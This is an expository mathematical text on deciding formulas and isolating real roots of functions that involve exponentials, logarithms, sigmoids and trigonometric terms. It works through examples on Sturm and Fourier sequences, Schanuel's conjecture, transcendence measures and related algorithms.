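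We can now find the sign of g(x) = 3x − e^x at the zero of f(x) = 3 − e^x, which took four halvings by bisection. The product f′g is −e^x(3x − e^x). Dividing by 3 − y amounts to setting e^x = 3, which leaves 9 − 9x. The sequence is therefore 3 − e^x and 9 − 9x, with a cut at 1. To the left of the cut both functions are positive, so there are no sign changes. Just to the right of it the signs are + and −, and far to the right they are − and −, so one sign change disappears. The query is 1, so g is positive at some zero of f, and "there is an x with 3x − e^x > 0" is true. As before, the computation needed only the sign of 3 − e.

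Three queries give the full count for one g. If g is positive at c₊ zeros of f, negative at c₋ and zero at c₀, then

- the query with 1 in place of g gives c₊ + c₋ + c₀,
- the query with g gives c₊ − c₋,
- the query with g² gives c₊ + c₋.

In the example all three queries are 1, so c₊ = 1 and the other two counts are 0.

For several functions g₁, …, gₛ, the method adds one function at a time and makes queries with products of the functions and their squares. At each step it keeps only the sign combinations that occur at zeros of f, so their number never exceeds the number of zeros, even though 3^s combinations are possible.

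It first finds the sign patterns at the zeros of each gⱼ. Patterns in which no function is zero occur between these zeros, and by Rolle's theorem the derivative of the product g₁⋯gₛ has a zero between each consecutive pair. Querying the signs at the zeros of this derivative finds those patterns, and evaluating the functions at the two ends of the interval finds any that remain. The formula "there is an x with Ψ(x)" is true if and only if at least one of the patterns found makes Ψ true.

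### The bound, if signs at algebraic numbers are free

For a formula Ψ and an interval with algebraic endpoints, the method takes

O(sδ(sd + δ)¹³ log³(sd + δ) + δ(sd + δ)⁴|Ψ|)

steps. The letters have the following meanings:

- s is the number of functions gᵢ(x) = Gᵢ(x, φ(x)) in the formula.
- d is the highest total degree of the polynomials Gᵢ.
- δ is the degree of Φ, which is 1 for e^x and 2 for the sigmoid.
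- |Ψ| is the length of the formula.

A step is one arithmetic operation or comparison on rational numbers, however many digits they have.

The exponent 13 is the sum of 4 and 9. The derivative of the product can have on the order of δ(sd + δ)⁴ zeros, which limits the number of queries for each gᵢ. Each query takes on the order of (sd + δ)⁹ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The second term of the bound is the number of steps needed to check Ψ against every sign pattern.

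For two functions of degree 3 in x and e^x, sd + δ is 7, and 7¹³ is about 10¹¹. With the sigmoid in place of e^x, sd + δ is 8, and 8¹³ is about 5 × 10¹¹. For four functions of degree 3 in x and e^x, sd + δ is 13, and 13¹³ is about 3 × 10¹⁴. These numbers mainly show how fast the bound grows, since the O notation hides an unknown constant factor.

The fourth-power bound is higher than necessary for e^x. If F has degree n in x and m in e^x, the Pólya–Szegő estimate gives at most (n + 1)(m + 1) − 1 real zeros, which is only quadratic in the degrees. Barbagallo, Jeronimo and Sabia (2023) show in *On the Zeros of Univariate E-Polynomials* that some functions attain this bound, which refutes a conjecture of Daniel Richardson.

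The bound also leaves out the work of finding signs at algebraic numbers. The method assumes an oracle that returns the sign of P(a, φ(a)) for any polynomial P with integer coefficients and any algebraic a in the domain. It may call the oracle on the order of sδ(sd + δ)¹¹ times, about 4 × 10⁹ for the two functions of degree 3. The number is large partly because a function may be zero at a cut point. The method then has to check the function's derivatives until it finds a non-zero one, which gives the function's signs just to the left and right of the point.

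### Removing the oracle for exponentials

Barbagallo, Jeronimo and Sabia's *Zero counting for a class of univariate Pfaffian functions* (2015) gives an algorithm that can replace the oracle for e^(h(x)), where h is a polynomial with integer coefficients. The algorithm has to find the sign of P(a, e^(h(a))). If h(a) = 0, the exponential is 1 and P(a, e^(h(a))) is algebraic. Otherwise, Lindemann's theorem provides the zero test.

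If the number is not zero, the algorithm still needs a limit on how many digits it must compute to determine the sign. In 1978, Michel Waldschmidt proved explicit lower bounds on the distance of such numbers from zero, the kind of bound that the sign test described by Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti requires.

The resulting decision procedure needs no oracle and no conjecture. Apart from a small term for checking the patterns, its cost is at most

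(2dH)^O(s⁷d⁶),

where d now also limits the degree of h, and H is the largest absolute value of any coefficient in the Gᵢ and h. The procedure can also search the whole real line.

The exponent d⁶ already appears in the bound for a single query. The product of all the polynomials whose roots are cut points can have degree about 10d³, and the algorithm may have to try about 10d³ derivatives at each cut point. Both numbers are factors of the exponent. By these estimates, the product of the polynomials could have degree 378 and coefficients with about 275 digits when d = 3 and H = 1.

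For two functions of degree 3 with coefficients up to 3, s⁷d⁶ is 93,312 and 2dH is 18. Even if the constant hidden in the exponent is only 1, the bound has more than 117,000 digits. The earlier figure of 10¹¹ was so much smaller because it left out the work of determining signs at algebraic numbers.

The oracle can be removed for the sigmoid as well. Multiplying a polynomial in x and σ(x) by a high enough power of 1 + e^x turns it into a polynomial in x and e^x. The factor is always positive, so the sign does not change.

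### Several variables that share one exponential

The procedure extends to sentences of the form "there are x₁, …, xₙ such that Ψ holds" if every exponential in Ψ is a power of the same e^(h(x₁, …, xₙ)). For example, to decide whether there are x₁ and x₂ with x₁² + x₂² < 4 and x₁e^(x₁x₂) > 5, the procedure sets z = x₁x₂. The reduction from the 2008 procedure then removes x₁ and x₂, leaving a one-variable question about z and e^z.

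The total cost is at most

(2dH)^((sd)^O(n)).

The bound is doubly exponential in the number of variables, because each additional variable multiplies the exponent of 2dH by some fixed power of sd.

### Identifying zeros by signs

A program that works with the zeros of exponential polynomials also needs a way to refer to them. Bisection describes each zero by an interval, while a Thom encoding uses a list of signs. For a root of an ordinary polynomial, these are the signs of all the derivatives at that root. For example, the derivatives of x² − 2 are 2x and 2, so the root −√2 has signs (−, +) and the root √2 has signs (+, +). No two roots of the same polynomial have the same list.

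For exponential polynomials, the pseudo-derivatives that the bisection procedures use take the place of the derivatives. Barbagallo and colleagues list them for f(x) = (6x − 1)e^(2x) − (8x + 1)e^x − 1:

- (12x + 4)e^x − (8x + 9)
- (12x + 16)e^x − 8
- 12x + 28
- 12

The function has three zeros, near −3.15, −0.70 and 0.755. Their encodings are (+, −, −, +), (−, −, +, +) and (+, +, +, +). (*Decision problem for a class of univariate Pfaffian functions* prints a minus as the first sign for the first zero, but f increases there, so it must be a plus.)

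The encodings also give the order of the zeros. For the first two zeros, the last sign that differs is the third, the sign of 12x + 28. The next function in the list, 12, is positive, so 12x + 28 is increasing, and the zero where it is negative lies to the left of the other.

Computing the encodings of all zeros of F(x, e^x) costs at most (2dH)^O(d²²). If h has a higher degree, the bound becomes (2dH)^(d^O(d)).

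Even with Thom encodings, one cannot calculate with these zeros as one can with algebraic numbers, because the sum of two zeros need not be a zero of any function in the class. The numbers ln 2, 1 and √2 are zeros of e^x − 2, x − 1 and x² − 2. Suppose that ln 2 + 1 and ln 2 + √2 were also zeros of functions F(x, e^x) with F ≠ 0. Since e^(ln 2 + 1) = 2e and e^(ln 2 + √2) = 2e^√2, both e and e^√2 would be algebraic over the field generated by ln 2. They would therefore be algebraically dependent, which contradicts the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem.

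### Worst-case bounds and running times

The bounds limit the computation needed for the hardest formula of a given size, and an easy formula may need far less. For the sentence "there is an x with 2.718281828x − e^x > 0" from the discussion of bisection, H is about 2.7 × 10⁹ when the coefficients are written as integers, and the bound contains a power of H. But the Tarski query needs only the sign of 2.718281828 − e, and ten decimals are enough to find it. A program that computes digits only until the sign is clear would stop there, and would need Waldschmidt's estimate only to guarantee a limit in advance.

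There are also cheaper ways to get partial information. Barbagallo and colleagues prove that every zero of F(x, e^(h(x))) is smaller in absolute value than

max{3H, 4T + 1, ((8n/δ) ln n)^(1/δ)},

where H and T limit the coefficients of F and h, n is the degree of F in x, and δ is now the degree of h. For 3x − e^x this gives 9, so a search for zeros can start with the interval from −9 to 9. The dependence on n is close to the best possible, because xⁿe^(−x) − 1 has a zero beyond n ln n for every n ≥ 3.

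They also generalise the Budan–Fourier theorem, which bounds the number of zeros by counting sign changes in the list of derivatives. For the function with three zeros, the signs of f and its pseudo-derivatives are (−, +, −, −, +) far to the left and all positive far to the right. The number of sign changes drops from three to zero, which implies that f has either three zeros or one, counted with multiplicity. The test requires only the leading coefficients, but it does not determine which of the two numbers is correct.

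*Decision problem for a class of univariate Pfaffian functions* reports neither an implementation nor timings for the Sturm method. The implementation in Redlog uses bisection, so the procedure with a proven bound is not the one with a working program. No published comparison shows which is faster on formulas of practical size.

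## How are the real roots of nested exponentials and logarithms found?

The procedures for P(x, e^x) cannot handle e^(e^x), where one exponential is inside another, or e^x ln x, which mixes two transcendental functions. Adam Strzeboński published root isolation algorithms for three larger classes of functions of one variable in 2008, 2009 and 2012. Like the earlier procedures, they use derivatives to separate the zeros of a function. They also have to recognise when a number is exactly zero, and Lindemann's theorem is no longer enough for that. According to Chen and colleagues, the completeness of all three algorithms relies on Schanuel's conjecture.

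We can follow the first algorithm on the equation e^(e^x) = 5x + 3, which asks for the zeros of

f(x) = e^(e^x) − 5x − 3.

### Exp-log functions

The 2008 algorithm covers exp-log functions. Strzeboński (2019), in *Asymptotic Solutions of Polynomial Equations with Exp-Log Coefficients*, defines these as the functions built from x, constants, exp and log by addition, multiplication and composition. This includes division, because 1/x = x·e^(−ln(x²)), and real powers, because x^r = e^(r ln x) for positive x. The sigmoid is therefore an exp-log function, and so is a sigmoid applied to another sigmoid.

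The domain of an exp-log function consists of finitely many open intervals. For example, ln(x² − 2) is defined for x < −√2 and for x > √2. Finding the domain is itself a root isolation problem, because a logarithm is defined only where its argument is positive.

On each of these intervals, the function has finitely many zeros unless it is zero everywhere. The second case is easy to overlook. Setting c = 1 in one of Strzeboński's examples gives

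e^(ln((x − 1)²)/2) − x + 1,

which equals |x − 1| − (x − 1). It is zero for every x > 1 and positive for every x < 1.

### Differentiating until a constant is left

Repeated differentiation turns any polynomial into a constant, but never e^x + e^(x²). Hong and Strzeboński (2017), in *Algorithm for computing semi-Fourier sequences of expressions involving exponentiations and integrations*, show how to reach a constant by also removing exponential factors. Multiplying e^x + e^(x²) by e^(−x) gives 1 + e^(x² − x), whose derivative is (2x − 1)e^(x² − x). Dropping the exponential factor leaves 2x − 1, whose derivative is 2.

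In a semi-Fourier sequence, each function after the first is the derivative of the previous one, optionally multiplied by a function that is never zero on the domain, and the last function must be constant. For example, 1 + e^(x² − x), 2x − 1 and 2 form a semi-Fourier sequence. The pseudo-derivatives used for P(x, e^x) use the same idea.

To find a semi-Fourier sequence for a nested function, the algorithm lists the function's exponentials and logarithms from innermost to outermost. It then treats the function as a polynomial in the outermost one and removes terms in the same order as the earlier procedures do for e^x or ln x. Unlike in those procedures, the coefficients may themselves contain exponentials and logarithms, so removing a coefficient requires a semi-Fourier sequence for it. The process ends because each round either lowers the degree in the outermost function or eliminates that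 function.

In the example, the outermost function is e^(e^x), and the term without it is −5x − 3. Two differentiations remove this term and leave (e^x + e^(2x))e^(e^x). Dividing by e^x·e^(e^x) gives 1 + e^x, and one more differentiation and division gives 1. The sequence is

- e^(e^x) − 5x − 3
- e^x·e^(e^x) − 5
- 1 + e^x
- 1

Each differentiation loses at most one zero, by Rolle's theorem. A function with a sequence of m entries therefore has at most m − 1 zeros on each interval of its domain, unless it is zero everywhere there. This proves, without Schanuel's conjecture, that the number of zeros is finite.

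The sequences can be long. Hong and Strzeboński list 12 functions for e^x ln x + e^(x²) + x, so by this count it could have up to 11 zeros. It has exactly one, because it increases from −∞ to +∞ over x > 0. An example in the 2008 paper, with exponentials nested five deep, needs 23 functions. Another, e^x(e^(1/x − e^(−x)) − e^(1/x)) + 5, needs 34.

### Counting zeros by sign changes

The signs of the functions in the sequence give a sharper count. This count uses a weak Fourier sequence, in which each function has the same sign as the derivative of the one before it and the last function is never zero. Multiplying some functions in a semi-Fourier sequence by −1, if necessary, turns it into a weak Fourier sequence.

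f and its derivative have opposite signs just before a zero of f and the same sign just after it, so a sign change between the first two functions disappears there. Zeros of the later functions can only remove further sign changes in pairs. As in the Budan–Fourier theorem, the number of zeros of f between a and b, counted with multiplicity, therefore equals the drop in sign changes from a to b or is less than it by an even number. If the drop is 0, there are no zeros, and if it is 1, there is exactly one.

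| | far left | x = 0.2 | x = 0.3 | far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^(e^x) − 5x − 3 | + | − | − | + |
| e^x·e^(e^x) − 5 | − | − | + | + |
| 1 + e^x | + | + | + | + |
| 1 | + | + | + | + |
| sign changes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The dominant term determines the sign at each far end. On the far right that term is e^(e^x), and on the far left, where e^(e^x) approaches 1, it is −5x.

The number of sign changes drops by 2 from one end of the interval to the other, so f has two zeros or none. To find out which, the algorithm that Chen and colleagues describe looks for the first later function such that the list from that function onward loses exactly one sign change. Here that is the second function, e^x·e^(e^x) − 5. It must have exactly one zero, r, and repeatedly halving the interval shows that r lies between 0.2 and 0.3.

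The algorithm must next determine whether f is zero at r. For x between 0.2 and 0.3, f(x) is at most e^(e^0.3) − 5·0.2 − 3 ≈ −0.14, so f is negative on this whole interval, including at r. The number of sign changes drops by one to the left of 0.2 and by one again to the right of 0.3, so f has exactly one zero on each side, near −0.110 and 0.568.

### The zero test for constants

All the signs in the example came from computing digits, which works only for nonzero numbers. The algorithm therefore needs a zero test for constants built by nesting exp and log, such as f(1/2) = e^√e − 11/2.

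Such a test can also reveal that an entire function is zero. The example that equals |x − 1| − (x − 1) has the derivative

e^(ln((x − 1)²)/2)/(x − 1) − 1.

Differentiating again gives exactly zero, so this expression is constant for x > 1. At x = 2 it equals e^((ln 1)/2) − 1 = 0. The original function is therefore also constant, and it is zero at x = 2, so it is zero for every x > 1.

In 1969, Daniel Richardson gave an algorithm for recognising zeros among exp-log expressions. It generates sequences similar to semi-Fourier sequences, but according to Hong and Strzeboński, the sign changes in Richardson's sequences do not bound the number of zeros. Strzeboński says that the currently known zero test for constants relies on Schanuel's conjecture to terminate.

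We can see how the conjecture helps from the constant

e^(1 + √e) − e·e^√e.

The exponent 1 + √e is the sum of the exponents 1 and √e. Replacing e^(1 + √e) by e·e^√e makes the two terms cancel, so the constant is exactly zero. Relations between logarithms, such as ln 6 = ln 2 + ln 3, can also make terms cancel.

Once all such relations have been used, the remaining exponents and logarithms are linearly independent over the rationals. Each adds one new number, either an exponential or a logarithm. Schanuel's conjecture implies that these new numbers are algebraically independent, so a polynomial in them is zero only if all its coefficients are zero. Any constant that does not cancel by algebra is then non-zero, and computing enough digits gives its sign.

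In e^√e − 11/2, for example, the exponents are 1/2 and √e, which are linearly independent because √e is irrational. If the conjecture holds, √e and e^√e are algebraically independent, so e^√e cannot equal 11/2. Lindemann's theorem does not apply because the exponent √e is transcendental. However, a calculator gives e^√e ≈ 5.20, which shows that the expression is nonzero without any conjecture.

If Schanuel's conjecture is false, some constant might be zero without any algebraic relation that implies it. The test would then compute digits forever, but it would not return a wrong answer, because it reports "zero" only after an exact algebraic derivation and "non-zero" only after computing enough digits to prove it. The same is true of the root isolation algorithm, so any list of intervals it returns is correct. The proof that e^(e^x) − 5x − 3 has two zeros does not depend on the conjecture,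 because computing digits was enough at every step.

Computing digits can take an enormous amount of computation even for constants that are easy to handle by algebra. van der Hoeven gives the example e^(E + 1/E) − e^E, where E is an iterated exponential. For E = e^(e^(e^e)), the two terms agree in roughly their first 1.6 million digits. But the difference equals e^E(e^(1/E) − 1), which is positive because 1/E is. He combines floating-point computation with asymptotic expansions to exploit such simplifications.

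### Certifying a double zero

A zero that f shares with its derivative is harder to recognise, because its location may be known only as the solution of an equation. Consider

e^(e^x) − ex − e.

At x = 0 this function and its derivative, e^x·e^(e^x) − e, both equal e − e = 0, so the graph touches the x-axis there. The isolation algorithm finds a small interval containing the only zero r of the derivative, but as before, shrinking the interval can never show that the function is exactly zero at r.

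Schanuel's conjecture restricts where such coincidences can occur. Suppose e^(e^x) − 5x − 3 and the second function in its sequence, e^x·e^(e^x) − 5, were both zero at r. With y = e^r and z = e^(e^r), we would have z = 5r + 3 and yz = 5. The numbers r, y and z would then satisfy two independent equations, so no two of them could be algebraically independent. But the conjecture implies that two of them are algebraically independent unless r and y are linearly dependent over the rationals, so the functions could share a zero only in that case.

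That leaves two possibilities. If r = 0, then z = e, but the first equation gives z = 3. If y = qr for some rational q, the equations imply that r is algebraic and non-zero, and e^r = qr would then be algebraic too, which contradicts Lindemann's theorem. So if the conjecture holds, there is no common zero, and computing enough digits will eventually show this.

In the example with the double zero, the constant e adds the exponent 1. A common zero now requires a linear relation with integer coefficients among 1, r and e^r, and r = 0 is such a relation. An algorithm can alternate between computing more digits and trying possible relations. When it reaches r = 0, it can confirm this by substituting 0 into the derivative, which gives e − e = 0. The derivative has only one zero in the interval, so r is exactly 0. Substituting 0 into the original function then proves that the function is also zero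 there.

In *On the Zeros of Exponential Polynomials*, Chonev, Ouaknine and Worrell (2023) study sums of terms P(t)e^(λt), where P is a polynomial with algebraic coefficients and λ is an algebraic number that may be complex. They avoid double zeros by factoring each sum first. For example, e^(2t) − 6te^t + 9t² has double zeros near 0.619 and 1.512, but it is the square of e^t − 3t, which has simple zeros at the same points. Their general proof that the factors have only simple zeros uses Schanuel's conjecture.

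To find the real zeros of a factor in a bounded interval, the method covers the interval with discs in the complex plane, centred on the real line. An integral around the edge of each disc gives the number of zeros inside it. This number is an integer, so an approximate value of the integral is enough to determine it. Non-real zeros occur in conjugate pairs, and each disc contains both members of a pair or neither, so an odd count proves that there is a real zero. If the discs are small enough, each one contains either a single real zero or no zeros.

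### Trigonometric functions and arctangents

The sine has infinitely many zeros, so it has no semi-Fourier sequence on the whole line and is not an exp-log function. Strzeboński's second algorithm, in *Real root isolation for tame elementary functions* (2009), can handle it on a bounded interval. Chen and colleagues note that any polynomial in x, sin x and cos x is tame on such an interval, but usually not on the whole line. Unless such a function is identically zero, its zeros cannot accumulate anywhere, so a bounded interval contains only finitely many.

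The 2009 algorithm uses false derivatives. A false derivative of f has the same sign as f′ at the zeros of f, but may differ from f′ elsewhere. This is enough for the argument from Rolle's theorem, because f′ has opposite signs at two neighbouring simple zeros of f, so a continuous false derivative has a zero between them.

The advantage is that one can use the equation f = 0 to simplify the derivative. Take f(x) = σ(x) − x/2, where σ is the sigmoid. Its derivative is σ(x) − σ(x)² − 1/2. At a zero of f we have σ(x) = x/2, so the derivative there equals

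x/2 − x²/4 − 1/2 = −((x − 1)² + 1)/4.

This polynomial is a false derivative of f, and it is always negative. So f can cross zero only from positive to negative, and it has at most one zero. Since f is positive on the far left and negative on the far right, it has exactly one.

Strzeboński's 2012 algorithm returns to semi-Fourier sequences and adds the arctangent to exp and log. The derivative of arctan x is 1/(1 + x²), so differentiation removes arctangents in much the same way as logarithms. The larger class contains all the inverse trigonometric functions, and its members still have only finitely many zeros, unless they are zero on an entire interval. One example from the 2012 paper is

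2 arccos(x/2) − π/2 − (x/2)√(4 − x²) = 0.

Its solution, approximately 0.808, is the distance between the centres of two discs of radius 1 whose overlap is half the area of one disc.

Hong and Strzeboński extend the sequences to expressions that contain integrals, such as the error function, which has no formula in terms of exp, log and arctan. They do not give a root isolation algorithm for these expressions, because such an algorithm would need a zero test for constants that involve integrals.

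### Adding polynomial variables

Root isolation in one variable can also serve as the base phase of a cylindrical decomposition. *Cylindrical decomposition for systems transcendental in the first variable* (Strzeboński, 2011) covers this use. Its setting resembles McCallum and Weispfenning's, in which only one variable may occur inside a transcendental function and the others occur in polynomials.

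Exp-log functions fit into this scheme because projection removes a variable by taking discriminants and resultants, which are polynomials in the coefficients, and sums and products of exp-log functions are also exp-log functions. For example, in the sentence "there are x and z with z ≠ 0 and z² = 5x + 3 − e^(e^x)", the coefficients are exp-log functions of x, and removing z leads back to the zeros of e^(e^x) − 5x − 3. This function is negative between its zeros, for instance at x = 0, so the sentence is true, with x = 0 and z = √(3 − e) as one solution.

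When a formula contains several exp-log functions of x, the base phase must also order the zeros of different functions, which again requires the zero test. The procedure of Achatz and colleagues can do this unconditionally only because it allows a single, unnested exponential.

The computer algebra system Mathematica represents a root of a transcendental equation by the equation and an approximate value. Wolfram's documentation calls this an exact number, because the program can compute as many of its digits as the user wants. One example in the documentation gives 100 digits of a root near −1.4719.

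Computation time depends heavily on the method. Strzeboński compares two methods for finding the five complex roots y of y⁵ − e^x y − ln x = 0 at x = 1000. Computing them directly to 500 digits takes 68 milliseconds. Formulas that approximate the roots for large x give the same precision in 2 milliseconds, but their accuracy depends on x being large.

### Polynomials with irrational powers

For some functions, known theorems can replace Schanuel's conjecture. Poly-powers are like polynomials, but their exponents may be any real algebraic numbers, as in x^√2 − 3x + 1. Since x^√2 = e^(√2 ln x), poly-powers are exp-log functions for x > 0.

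*Positive root isolation for poly-powers* (2016) divides poly-powers into simple and non-simple, depending on how many of the exponents are linearly independent. It gives a complete method for simple poly-powers, based on the Gelfond–Schneider theorem. Under this theorem, a^b is transcendental if a and b are algebraic, a is not 0 or 1, and b is irrational.

The theorem is used here as Lindemann's theorem is used for P(x, e^x). If two coprime polynomials in x and x^√2 with integer coefficients are both zero at some a > 0, the same resultant argument shows that a and a^√2 are algebraic, so by the theorem a must be 1. There x and x^√2 both equal 1, so one can evaluate the polynomials exactly.

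The argument fails for a function that contains both x^√2 and x^√3, for the same reason it fails with several exponentials. Completeness for non-simple poly-powers again depends on Schanuel's conjecture.

### Polynomials in x, sin x and cos x

Chen and colleagues' algorithm for polynomials in x, sin x and cos x needs no conjecture, even over the whole real line. It is also the first to decide whether such a function has infinitely many roots.

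Take x sin x + cos x − 1. For large x, the term x sin x outweighs the others unless sin x is close to zero, so the roots must lie near multiples of π. The program's answer has three parts:

- Every multiple of 2π is a root, and the one at 0 is a double root.
- There are four other roots near the origin, at about ±2.33 and ±9.21.
- For every k ≥ 2, there is exactly one root between 2kπ + 2.64 and 2kπ + π, and the negative side mirrors this.

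The algorithm finds the repeating pattern by substituting t = tan(x/2), which turns the function into a polynomial in x and t divided by a denominator that is never zero. For large x, the term with the highest power of x dominates, so wherever the function is zero, t must be close to a root of that term's coefficient or very large. This shows where in each period the roots can lie. The algorithm then computes a point beyond which every period contains the same number of roots.

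The algorithm handles the remaining bounded interval one period at a time, using weak Fourier sequences. The zero test relies on the fact that tan a is transcendental for every non-zero algebraic number a, so an irreducible polynomial in x and tan x has only simple zeros, except perhaps at 0. Factoring the input therefore gives the multiplicity of every non-zero root of such a factor.

Chen and colleagues tested their Maple program on a desktop computer. It solved each of 21 examples from the literature in less than 2 seconds. It also solved all 160 randomly generated examples, 93% of them within a minute and the slowest within 3,000 seconds. In 59% of the examples, computing the weak Fourier sequences took more than a third of the total time.

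Combining the sine with exponentials makes the problem harder again. Chonev and colleagues can decide unconditionally whether a sum of terms P(t)e^(λt) with complex λ has infinitely many zeros t ≥ 0, provided the sum satisfies a linear differential equation with constant coefficients of order at most 8. They also show that a method for order 9 could be used to compute the Lagrange constant of any real algebraic number, which measures how closely fractions can approximate that number. Almost nothing is known about these constants for algebraic numbers of degree 3 or more.

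## Which formulas in several variables can be decided without a conjecture?

Formulas with several variables can be decided without any unproved conjecture if exponentials occur only in constants such as e^(1/2). An algorithm can also decide "there exists" statements that may require a variable to be an integer power of a fixed number, such as 2 or e. Neither class includes formulas that use the function e^x of a real variable x.

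### Constants such as e^(1/2)

The sentence

there are x and y with x² + y² = 1 and e^(1/2)x + e^(1/3)y = 2

asks whether a certain line meets the unit circle. The exponents have the common denominator 6, so with t = e^(1/6) the coefficients are t³ and t². We now ignore the value of t and treat it as a free variable. A line ax + by = c meets the unit circle exactly when c² ≤ a² + b², so eliminating x and y leaves

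t⁶ + t⁴ − 4 ≥ 0.

At t = e^(1/6) the left side is e + e^(2/3) − 4 ≈ 0.67, so the sentence is true.

The same steps work for any sentence of polynomial arithmetic that also contains rational powers of e as constants. The sentence may have any number of variables and may alternate "for all" and "there exists". If N is a common denominator of the exponents, we write t for e^(1/N) and eliminate the quantifiers, which leaves comparisons between zero and polynomials in t with integer coefficients. By Lindemann's theorem t is transcendental, so computing enough digits gives the sign of every polynomial that is not identically zero.

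The exponents can also be irrational algebraic numbers. For example, e and e^√2 are algebraically independent, so they need two parameters. Extra parameters make elimination slower. In the bound that Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti quote for a block of "there exists" quantifiers, having k parameters multiplies the bound's exponent by k + 1.

The method is not guaranteed to stop for a sentence that contains both e and π, because nobody has proved that these two numbers are algebraically independent.

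### Calculating with e and π directly

Eliminating quantifiers with t free gives an answer for every value of t, but we need only one. We could instead run a procedure such as CAD directly on numbers like e^(1/6), but CAD normally calculates only with algebraic numbers. *Computation in Real Closed Infinitesimal and Transcendental Extensions of the Rationals* (de Moura and Passmore, 2013) presents a library that can also handle transcendental constants. The library provides the arithmetic that a decision procedure needs, but not the procedure itself.

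The library starts from the rational numbers and adds new numbers one at a time. To add a transcendental number τ, the user supplies a program that encloses τ in smaller and smaller intervals. The library includes such programs for e and π. It stores every number built from τ as a fraction of two polynomials in τ. For example, it stores the sum of π/2 and 1/(π + 1) as

(π²/2 + π/2 + 1)/(π + 1).

If the numerator is the zero polynomial, the number is zero. Otherwise the library shrinks the interval around τ until the resulting interval for the fraction no longer contains zero. The endpoints are fractions whose denominators are powers of 2, because arithmetic is much more efficient with these than with general fractions, according to *Computing with field extensions* (2013), a post by de Moura.

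The user can then add roots of polynomials whose coefficients contain τ. For example, e^(1/6) can be obtained as the positive root of x⁶ − e. The library also supports infinitesimals, which some decision methods for "there exists" statements need. Each infinitesimal is positive but smaller than every positive number added before it. With infinitesimals, a polynomial can have several roots larger than every real number, so no interval with rational endpoints can separate them. The library distinguishes these roots by the signs of derivatives, as in a Thom encoding.

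The user must guarantee that each new number is transcendental relative to those already present. Both π and √π are transcendental, but √π is a root of x² − π, so it is not transcendental relative to π. If the user adds √π as a transcendental number after π, a sign test may run forever.

One of de Moura and Passmore's tests extends the rationals with both π and e, so no known theorem guaranteed that it would finish. It then adds an infinitesimal and a root of each of five polynomials, most of which have earlier roots among their coefficients. The library isolated all the roots in 0.28 seconds. Much of this speed comes from a representation that avoids fractions. Without it, the fourth polynomial took 31 seconds, and the fifth was unfinished after 30 minutes.

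Another test compares the library with nlsat, the solver for polynomial arithmetic in the theorem prover Z3, on isolating the roots y of y³ + x³ + 1, where x is a root of a polynomial of degree 15. The library took 0.05 seconds, while nlsat had not finished after 30 minutes. This problem contains neither e nor π, so the gain comes from better handling of algebraic numbers. The library is a module of Z3, and de Moura's source file *realclosure.h* (2013) was still in Z3's code in April 2025.

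### Entropic risk without Schanuel's conjecture

Treating a constant as a parameter was enough to remove Schanuel's conjecture from a problem about stochastic games. Such a game has finitely many states. In each state one of two players chooses an action, chance determines the next state, and every visited state pays a reward. If X is the total reward, the entropic risk with base e and aversion factor η > 0 is

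−(1/η) ln E[e^(−ηX)],

where E stands for the average. This measure gives bad outcomes more weight than the ordinary average does. For a coin flip that pays 0 or 1, the average reward is 0.5, but the entropic risk with η = 1 is −ln((1 + e^(−1))/2), about 0.38.

The entropic risk threshold problem asks whether the risk reaches a given rational number. For the coin flip and the threshold 3/8, the condition is (1 + e^(−1))/2 ≤ e^(−3/8). With t = e^(1/8) this becomes

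2t⁵ − t⁸ − 1 ≥ 0.

The left side is about 0.018, so the risk does reach 3/8.

For a whole game, the sentence has one variable per state, which stands for the average of e^(−ηX) when play starts there. An equation links each variable to those of the possible next states, with a maximum or minimum over the available actions depending on whose turn it is. Polynomial arithmetic can express maxima and minima, since z = max(x, y) means that z ≥ x, z ≥ y, and z equals x or y. The only transcendental constants are rational powers of e^(−η).

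*Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games* (2023) used polynomial arithmetic for instances where all the numbers are algebraic. For base e, its proof relied on Macintyre and Wilkie's theorem, which assumes Schanuel's conjecture. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti instead treat e^(−η) as a parameter, eliminate the variables, and then evaluate the remaining polynomials. Their method takes at most exponential time for every fixed algebraic η.

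### Root barriers

To prove a time limit like this, one has to know in advance how many digits the evaluation may need. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti therefore define a root barrier for a number ξ. It is a function σ such that every non-constant polynomial p with integer coefficients satisfies

p(ξ) = 0 or |p(ξ)| ≥ e^(−σ(d, h)),

where d is the degree of p and h is the largest absolute value of its coefficients.

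For ξ = 2 we can take σ = 0, because p(2) is an integer and therefore either zero or at least 1 in absolute value. For ξ = √2, a linear polynomial has a value of the form a + b√2. If this value is not zero, multiplying it by a − b√2 gives the non-zero integer a² − 2b², so |a + b√2| is at least 1/(|a| + |b|√2), which is at least 1/(2.42h).

For transcendental numbers, number theorists call such a bound a transcendence measure. Waldschmidt's paper of 1978 gives one for π:

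2⁴⁰ d(ln h + d ln d)(1 + ln d), for h ≥ 16.

For a cubic polynomial with h = 16, this is about 4.2 × 10¹³. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti's sign test would then compute π to about 25 trillion decimal places. As with the Sturm method, a practical program could stop once the sign is clear.

### Integer powers of a fixed number

The second class fixes a number ξ > 0 and allows the condition "x is an integer power of ξ" alongside polynomial comparisons. For ξ = e, the integer powers are …, 1/e, 1, e, e², …. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti study sentences of this type whose quantifiers are all "there exists".

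Formulas in this class can refer to the integer powers of e, but they cannot define the function e^x of a real variable. A formula can require that x = eⁿ for some integer n, but it cannot then use n as a number, as in 3n = eⁿ. If a formula could define e^x, the class could also define the integers, as the numbers x for which e^x is an integer power of e. It could then express Hilbert's tenth problem, which no algorithm can decide, but an algorithm does decide this class for ξ = e. The class therefore cannot describe a sigmoid neuron whose input ranges over the reals.

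Formulas about integer powers of a number ξ can express linear equations in integers, because multiplying powers adds their exponents. For example, if ξ ≠ 1, then 2m + 3n = 7 has an integer solution if and only if there are integer powers x and y of ξ with x²y³ = ξ⁷.

Suppose we want to decide, for ξ = e, whether

there are x and z such that x is an integer power of e and z² = 10x − 20 − x².

The algorithm writes every variable as a product u·v, where u is an integer power of e and v is either 0 or satisfies 1 ≤ |v| < e. For example, −5 is e times about −1.84. A variable x is an integer power of e exactly when its factor v is 1. The other v factors are real numbers in a bounded range, and the algorithm eliminates them by polynomial arithmetic, with e as a parameter. Here z = uv, and eliminating v leaves the condition that 10x − 20 − x² is either zero or at least u² and less than e²u². All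 remaining variables range over the integer powers of e.

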